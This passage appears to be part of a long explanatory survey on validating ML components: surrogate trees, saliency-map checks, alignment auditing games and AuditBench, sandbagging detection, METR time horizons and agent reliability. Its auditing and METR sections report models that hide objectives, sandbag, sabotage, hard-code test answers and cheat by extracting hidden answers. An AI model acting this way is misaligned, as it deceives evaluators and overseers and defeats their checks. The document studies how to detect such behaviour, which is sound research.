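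These matrices are weaker surrogates than trees or automata. They can separate two collections of text without predicting what the language model will write next, and if the collections differ in style as well as truth, the matrices may detect the style. They are also hard to read, since ten directions and their 55 squares and products would give a matrix with 4,225 entries. They also transfer unreliably between embedding models. Matrices fitted to one model's embeddings classified another's with 63.0% accuracy, but the reverse gave 50.5%, about the same as guessing. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) uses similar models to classify the safety of prompts and responses.

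### How 98% agreement can miss every failure

The runway-light detector misses the lights in 2.1% of approaches. A surrogate with the single rule "the detector always reports the lights" agrees with it in the other 97.9%. That matches the drone trees' fidelity, but this surrogate predicts none of the failures.

If a component fails on a share p of inputs and the surrogate disagrees with it on a share d, the surrogate must reproduce at least

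1 − d/p

of the failures. When d is as large as p, this guarantees nothing. For a component that fails in 2% of cases, a fidelity of 99.8% would guarantee that the surrogate reproduces nine failures in ten. By the rule of three, showing that fidelity takes about 1,500 fresh inputs without a disagreement.

A more efficient approach is to measure fidelity separately where it matters, on known failures and near the boundary of the envelope. Farooq and Iqbal partly did this by checking where their trees and networks disagreed. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, which they take as the reason the collision rates matched. But interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of all decisions were made that close to another drone. If that share was also 7%, the trees were as faithful there as elsewhere, but if it was 1%, they disagreed with the networks on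 about 15% of the decisions most likely to cause a collision.

Test data may contain few cases near the boundary, but the search methods described earlier can generate more. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Jodat, 2026) uses such a search and derives readable rules for when a system fails. These rules describe test results rather than the component's outputs, which is enough for an engineer who mainly wants the envelope.

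It also helps to search for inputs where the surrogate and the network disagree, because each one found can be used to improve the surrogate. Comparing two automata is one such search. If each question in a decision tree tests a single network input, every leaf covers a box of inputs, and a verifier could try to prove that the network gives the leaf's output everywhere in that box. Fidelity would be 100% in any box where the proof succeeded. A tree with 1,800 leaves would need 1,800 proofs.

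### Putting the surrogate into service

If the engineer deploys the surrogate instead of the network, its fidelity no longer matters, because any proof about it applies to the component in use. Bastani and colleagues showed this on a simplified version of Pong, using a tree with 31 nodes that played 50 perfect games. A program that solves logical formulas still found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to correct the action there, ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

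The original network did not fail from that position, so the flaw came from the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues could not know whether the network had other flaws. Testing also has to start again, as it does with a retrained network.

### Building a readable model from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against deploying an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary, she reasons, and any other explanation is wrong in places users can't identify. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for records with meaningful features. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

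The promoter tree and the drone bound support Rudin's point about explanations, but the evidence on accuracy is more mixed. On heart disease, the tree grown directly from the data was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, while the tree extracted from the network was only 2.7 points less accurate. A good tree therefore existed, as Rudin would expect, but the older algorithm failed to find it from the data alone. Extracting a tree from a network is compatible with her argument, provided the tree is deployed instead of the network.

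Better algorithms may make the teacher unnecessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance of size and performance. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a tree directly, usually within two hours, while VIPER and its teacher can take eight. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that if no tree approximates the teacher well, the extracted tree will perform poorly.

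A decision tree can be too large for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can trace the rules behind one decision in a large VIPER tree but cannot work out its decisions themselves. A drone's tree applies at most 15 tests per decision, which is easy to follow, but nobody can hold all 1,800 tests in mind. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look only at the parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

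Raw sensor data are the strongest reason to keep a network. The Pong tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software extracts from the image. The drone trees reached a fidelity of only 78.2% using the 14 numbers the drones observe, and needed hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, to reach 97.9%. A camera image has far more numbers, and a question about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a reader. The runway-light detector will therefore probably remain a network. The emergency-descent controller, with four inputs and 11 commands, is a good candidate for a tree. A car could combine the two, with a network that locates obstacles and a tree that decides when to brake. A proof about the tree would then hold only while the network located the obstacles correctly.

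## Controlled experiments in which the hidden structure is known

An explanation of an image classifier is harder to check than a surrogate, because nobody knows which parts of a picture the network used. Experimenters can get round this by training one network to rely on a particular shortcut, confirming that it does, and training a normal network for comparison. Investigators who don't know about the shortcut then examine the networks, and the experimenters count how often each method finds the shortcut and how often it raises a false alarm.

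### Scrambling the network

Explanations of image classifiers often use saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels with the largest attributions. If a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights a bird, the explanation looks right. But an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier, also outlines the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

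"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests that a saliency map should fail if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The second retrains the network on the same images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels, but on new images it does no better than chance. Both tests destroy the learned relation between images and correct labels, so a map that stays the same can't have depended on that relation.

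The gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, failed because its output hardly changed even when every weight was random. The combination of guided backpropagation and GradCAM also failed.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the bird after the weights in several layers were randomized, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones. A linear model shows why. If the output is Σ wᵢxᵢ and the reference image is black, the attribution to pixel i is wᵢxᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel (xᵢ = 0) whatever its weight. For a white digit on a black background, random weights therefore still give a map in the shape of the digit.

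Passing these tests is weak evidence for a method, since a map could change with the weights and still be wrong. Failing them may not be decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both passed the tests. When a picture has only one object, even an untrained network may have little else to highlight. Researchers still use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used them as a routine check on a new kind of classifier.

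### Planting a shortcut in an image classifier

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to use a known rule, which a network with random weights does not have. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays from the pre-puberty group, one of five age groups, so that the tag identified that group. Other networks learned from a striped pattern or a blurred background instead, and the researchers repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

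To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if it then assigned more than 85% of those images to the shortcut's class. A network could count as normal only if this rate stayed below 10% for every shortcut and class.

They then compared the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

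| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. On the dog photographs, the two kinds of network have almost the same scores, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag would learn very little about whether the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably reveals the blur.

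An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag will probably look at images without one, just as the audit of the poisoned Qwen model covered only messages without the trigger. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the network that relied on the tag with those of the normal network on untagged images. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods, and they concluded that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut.

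For the other three methods, that conclusion needs more support. The maps did differ, since 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. But the similarity between two normal networks trained separately is missing, and if it is also about 0.4, the difference can't be attributed to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from normal and reliant networks, and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. However, an engineer usually has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with.

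Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that don't score pixels. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the user tested for them by name. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It can expose the tag if the user starts from a tagged image, which again requires the user to have some suspicion.

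### What people concluded from the explanations

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, warning |
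|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the reliant network. Without a warning, users of SmoothGrad and TCAV still rated it one point below the normal network, while people without explanations gave both networks a 4. The explanations seem to have created some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the defective network.

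### Auditing games and AuditBench

Language models can contain more elaborate hidden structures than a tag, including objectives they have learned not to disclose. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

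People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. Its 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 behaviours such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and excessive optimism towards Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two methods of planting the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to disclose it.

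A behaviour is planted by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. The milder concealment training uses examples of evasive answers, and the stronger version also penalises confessions.

The investigator can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After each investigation it makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them is right. The table gives the average success rate over 16 runs per target.

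| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and lets the target continue a text. User-turn sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it begin an answer with chosen words. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them. On its own, the investigator did not use text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

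User-turn sampling worked especially well on the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the model wrote messages as a user, it claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed. Among the targets given the milder concealment training, the investigator found the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on the one trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

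The way researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. With generated prompts, text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of targets trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on targets trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and with stronger concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

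In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a single set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe what it has learned. They then attached the adapter to models that were not used to train it. An investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. However, Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool reached 58.0%, so the improvement may be very small.

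The adapter did better on a replica of the model from the first auditing game. It reported 16 of the 52 planted behaviours, whereas the model alone reported 2. But it never stated the objective that connected them, which was to get high scores from reward models. An engineer would still have had to infer that objective from the reported behaviours.

### Innocent models among the suspects

Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, and the investigator is told to identify it. An investigator that makes ten guesses isn't penalised if nine are wrong, so the success rates don't measure false alarms, which matter because a real auditor may be examining a model with nothing to find.

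*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which investigators tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or concealing a capability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models.

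In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single test question with its correct answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is no better than chance. This failure of detection matters less to a developer who only wants an accurate capability score, because the training removed the underperformance whether or not anyone had identified it.

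Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behavior, which probably explains much of the difference from the sandbagging game. Each experiment used five models, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

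### What extra access adds

Before a model is released, outside auditors can generally only query it, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. If access to a model's internals made hidden structure much easier to find, that would be a strong argument for giving auditors such access.

AuditBench gives only limited support for this. Tools that read or alter the target's activations (the numbers its layers pass along) raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the targets with document training and milder concealment. On targets with stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

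The investigator found one hidden behaviour, opposition to AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. The number rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more readable features, and to 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it was highest, at 15, with prefilling with generated prompts, which needs no access to internals.

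Sometimes the tool supplied a good clue and the investigator missed it. One target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The low scores for internal access therefore partly reflect the limits of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

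In the sandbagging game, activation-based detectors correctly flagged deception in one sandbagger, but odd habits in the harmless models also triggered them. The investigators had trouble deciding which results to trust. Being able to train the models helped them more than being able to read the models' internals.

Access to training data may also matter less than it seems. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data.

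### Does planting leave traces?

An obvious objection is that planted structure may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models with extra training on a narrow subject. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its original version, and calculated

dⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

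where hⱼ and h′ⱼ are the activations at word-piece j before and after the extra training, for the first five pieces of each text. If the extra training affected only its own subject, these differences should contain little information about it.

When Minder and colleagues added a multiple of dⱼ to a model's activations, the model began to write text like its training data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it produced a heading about a method for baking cakes. With this information, an investigator based on GPT-5 was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject of the training data as it was with chat alone, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

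These traces could make any tool that reads a model's internals look better than it would on an ordinarily trained model. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the extra training removed most of the effect, though it sometimes also weakened the behaviour they were planting. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded by using ordinary conversation for 90% of the training data for some of their test models. Sheshadri and colleagues vary the training method for a similar reason, but acknowledge that their models may still be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerge more diffusely.

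Planted structure can also be harder to find than structure a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models could sandbag without first reasoning about it in text that an investigator could read. A model that developed the strategy itself might leave such evidence, but it might also adapt to the investigation, which would make detection harder.

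### Behaviour that the researchers did not plant

Some studies have tried the same tools on behaviour from a model's original training. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in test models, and also found behaviours in Claude 4 that the model's developers had described. These results show that a tool can work on behaviours that were not planted, but nobody can count how many of those it missed.

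Shenoy and colleagues use an adapter that normally reports behaviour a model acquired after the version used to train the adapter. They also tested it on behaviour already present in that version. For two AuditBench behaviours, the reporting rates fell from 22% and 26% of answers to 8% and 10%. The lower rates are still above the 0% without an adapter, but the drop suggests that the adapter may be less useful for auditing a model's original training.

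In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese language models that give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain the suppressed knowledge. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions, tested the models on 90 of those that drew the least accurate answers, and assembled more than 1,500 true facts to check the answers against.

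Text completion without the chat format was among the most effective methods, as it had been in AuditBench. Showing the model examples of truthful answers and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects also worked well. The strongest methods transferred to larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers. This is good evidence that some methods for extracting known secrets transfer, but weaker evidence about whether they would uncover unknown ones, because the researchers already knew which subjects the models censored.

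Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns it. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a random share p of its trainable parameters to change, and calculate

R = (behaviour score with share p) / (behaviour score with all parameters)

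A model that already has the behaviour should reach a high R with a smaller share. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

The first experiment compared five models that had planted behaviours with five normal ones. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the parameters did. The second experiment used Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

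The result fits the earlier search, but it may have another explanation. Developers train models hard against abuse and drug advice, so any model might learn those behaviours more slowly than it learns to make false claims about code. A similar model that doesn't make such claims would be a better comparison. Kane and colleagues made that kind of comparison for Gemma 3, which can produce distressed-sounding answers in long conversations. With up to 25% of the parameters, Gemma 3 recovered the distress more fully than two models without the tendency.

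A useful value of p is hard to choose in advance. Gemma needed a p of 15% to 25% in the comparison with other models, but 5% was enough when Kane and colleagues compared distress with unrelated behaviours such as answering in Greek. The auditor also has to guess which behaviour to test for, though not the prompt that triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

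## Language models and agents: envelopes measured by task difficulty

Text has no natural axes like altitude for a flight controller or visibility for a runway-light detector. Two requests to fix a bug may have the same length and vocabulary, even though one requires changing a single character and the other takes a week of work. Researchers who want a performance envelope for a language model therefore have to construct its axes, usually starting from some measure of difficulty.

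The component is often an agent rather than a model alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with a harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. An agent's test results apply to the combination of model, harness and scaffold.

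### Task length as the axis

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the approach after finding that human completion time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure:

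1. Paid specialists, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length t. For some tasks METR has to rely on expert estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results.
4. The time horizon at a chosen success rate is the length at which the curve crosses that rate.

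The curve can be written as

P(success | t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the envelope formula with a single condition, t. For a required success rate τ, the envelope contains every task length up to the τ horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, the example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Those two values give k ≈ 0.58, and the last two rows of the table extend the same curve.

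| Required success rate | Longest task in the envelope |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min |
| 95% | about 2 min (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 7 s (extrapolated) |

The seven-second figure should not be treated as a finding about Claude. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But in METR's own fit, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the envelope by a factor of more than ten, so the headline 50% horizon is of little use to an engineer who needs a component to work nearly every time.

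Task length also leaves out other factors that affect whether a model succeeds. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separates the first two groups, and a curve that depends only on length t averages over it, just as a visibility band averages over wet and dry runways.

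### When the measurement fails

METR needs tasks on both sides of the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50% to estimate that length, and by early 2026 it was running out of hard tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

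METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

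A runway-light detector can't alter the fog it is tested in. An agent with access to a computer can alter its test, so the engineer has to check how it succeeded as well as whether it did. (Whether a model has a hidden objective is a separate question, for audits like those in the previous section.)

METR has since changed what it measures. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, it tested capabilities on five chosen tasks, including a constrained contest in training a small language model quickly. On 20 November it published a broader update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models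 remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### The same length, a different job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real tasks without help. Its figures, which come from the company's own research staff, also suggest that task length alone is not enough to measure difficulty.

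| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work made at least as much difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users.

A curve of METR's type, drawn through the two October figures with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported in May for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizons based on METR's chart at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

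Naam's ratios are hard to interpret because he compares companies' internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart, and the two define tasks and success differently. The direction of the gap is still credible, since METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do markedly worse when people judge their output as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. A horizon measured on METR's tasks is an envelope for tasks of that kind, and the method gives employers no basis for applying it to a different mix of work.

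Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. He argues that benchmark scores can put models in order but can't show how far apart they are, so a score twice as high need not mean twice the capability. This is a serious problem for measuring the speed of progress, but a smaller one for an envelope, which needs only an axis along which success falls predictably. Replacing every task length with its logarithm would leave the same tasks inside the envelope.

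### Demand profiles

A second approach gives each task several coordinates. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or keeping track of what other people believe. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to thousands of questions from 63 tasks, then compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models.

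For each scale, they plot a model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. A time horizon is defined the same way, but with task length instead of demand level. Separate abilities are more informative than a single number when two questions are hard for different reasons. For example, a model might have an ability of 4.5 in knowledge but only 2.5 in reasoning.

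| Question | Knowledge demand | Reasoning demand | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an obscure enzyme | 4 | 1 | Success |
| Solve a long logic puzzle | 1 | 4 | Failure |

Each question's demands add up to 5, so a scale of overall difficulty might rate them as equally hard. The profile separates them and gives an engineer a reason for the failure that can be written into an operational design domain (ODD).

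Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the demand levels to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. It did better than predictors that used numerical representations of the text or a fine-tuned language model, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data. Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Like the fidelity of a surrogate, that figure needs a baseline, because a predictor that always forecast success would be right as often as the model answered correctly.

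The better results on new tasks are the most useful part for an engineer, because a component in service will receive requests that nobody tested. However, a language model produces the ratings, and any blind spot it has will distort the axes. Rating also requires the whole question in advance, but an agent repairing software may discover only after an hour that the job depends on an undocumented file format.

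### Predicting each answer

Readable axes may be unnecessary if the aim is only to know which answers to trust. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models together with an assessor, a separate model that estimates from the question how likely the answer is to be right. The system rejects questions with low estimates, and the rest form a region with a measured error rate. The invented figures below describe 1,000 test questions.

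| Accept if estimated chance of success is at least | Questions accepted | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 70% | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| 90% | 250 | 12 | 4.8% |

An engineer who can tolerate 5% errors could use this system for a quarter of the questions. A rival that got 350 of the 1,000 wrong would score lower on a leaderboard, but it would be the better component if its assessor could pick out 400 questions with only 20 errors among them. Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to compete on this kind of predictability as well as on average scores.

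An assessor is a monitor that predicts errors directly, the kind Guérin and colleagues recommended for image classifiers. However, the 4.8% figure holds only for questions from the same source as the test questions. The boundary is also a threshold on another model's output, so nobody can state it in an ODD or explain it to a user beforehand.

### The same agent, the same task, a different result

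All of these methods treat success as a probability, partly because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, and small differences accumulate over a long task.

Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, measured how a model's results vary across repeated attempts at the same task. He used public records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks that need about 20 rounds of tool use on average. The records covered 22 models, each with three attempts per task. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three attempts on record, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time and 515 had mixed results.

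The mixed group, in which a model solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, makes up 22.5% of all combinations and 64% of those with any success. The average success rate is about 24%, but only 12.5% of combinations succeeded on all three attempts, which is the more relevant figure for an operator who needs consistent results.

Three attempts per task give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail three times in a row 51% of the time, so with more attempts it would probably have completed some of the tasks in the "always fail" group. Three successes in a row show only that the success rate is at least 37%, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the descent controller's 50 flights.

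Lee also looked for what distinguishes the good runs. For each task he listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other developers' models, and scored each run by its overlap with that list:

overlap = (tools in both the run and the list) / (tools in either)

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The difference was too small to detect in the first half of a run and grew towards the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

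Lee concludes that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. The timing fits the opposite explanation equally well, since an agent that has already gone wrong may try unusual tools to recover. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but it doesn't show which came first, and Lee concedes that an unobserved factor could affect both. The overlap is also a weak signal, since successful runs scored higher than failed ones in only 59.8% of the mixed combinations.

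He estimates that a monitor could restart the third of runs with the lowest overlap, three-quarters of the way through, and raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this. He assumes that a restarted run will match the overlap of successful runs, but an ordinary fresh attempt in the mixed group succeeds only about 49% of the time, so restarting would give only about half the estimated gain. A real monitor would also waste restarts on tasks the model never solves, because it couldn't identify in advance which tasks belong to the mixed group.

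### An operational profile for several agents

People often deal with unreliable agents by running several and taking a vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns its official hazard statements. Three models each read the pages of nine chemicals ten times. The system keeps a hazard statement if most of the models report it, and an answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right.

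They divide requests into substances with one hazard statement and substances with several, declare that these make up 20% and 80% of use, and weight the failure rates accordingly, as in the cell-based formula for classifiers. No model failed on the substances with one statement. The table gives failures on the others and the estimated failure rate over the whole profile. (Tunctürk and colleagues call this range a "reliability envelope", but it is an interval for a failure rate, not a set of operating conditions.)

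| Arrangement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, fitted to the observed results | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected the system against its weakest member but did not clearly beat the best one, which two weaker models can outvote if they make the same mistake. The software that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail together with probability Φ, the system's failure rate is

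v + (1 − v)Φ

so no number of extra models can bring the rate below v. At v = 5%, the calculated range rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the vote is hardly better than Gemini alone.

The calculated rows assume that the models fail independently, in which case Gemini and Qwen should have failed together about three times. They never did. This is weak evidence about larger samples, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three, and ten readings of the same page are far from ten independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of readings, the ranges widened to 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the vote, so the study doesn't show which is better.

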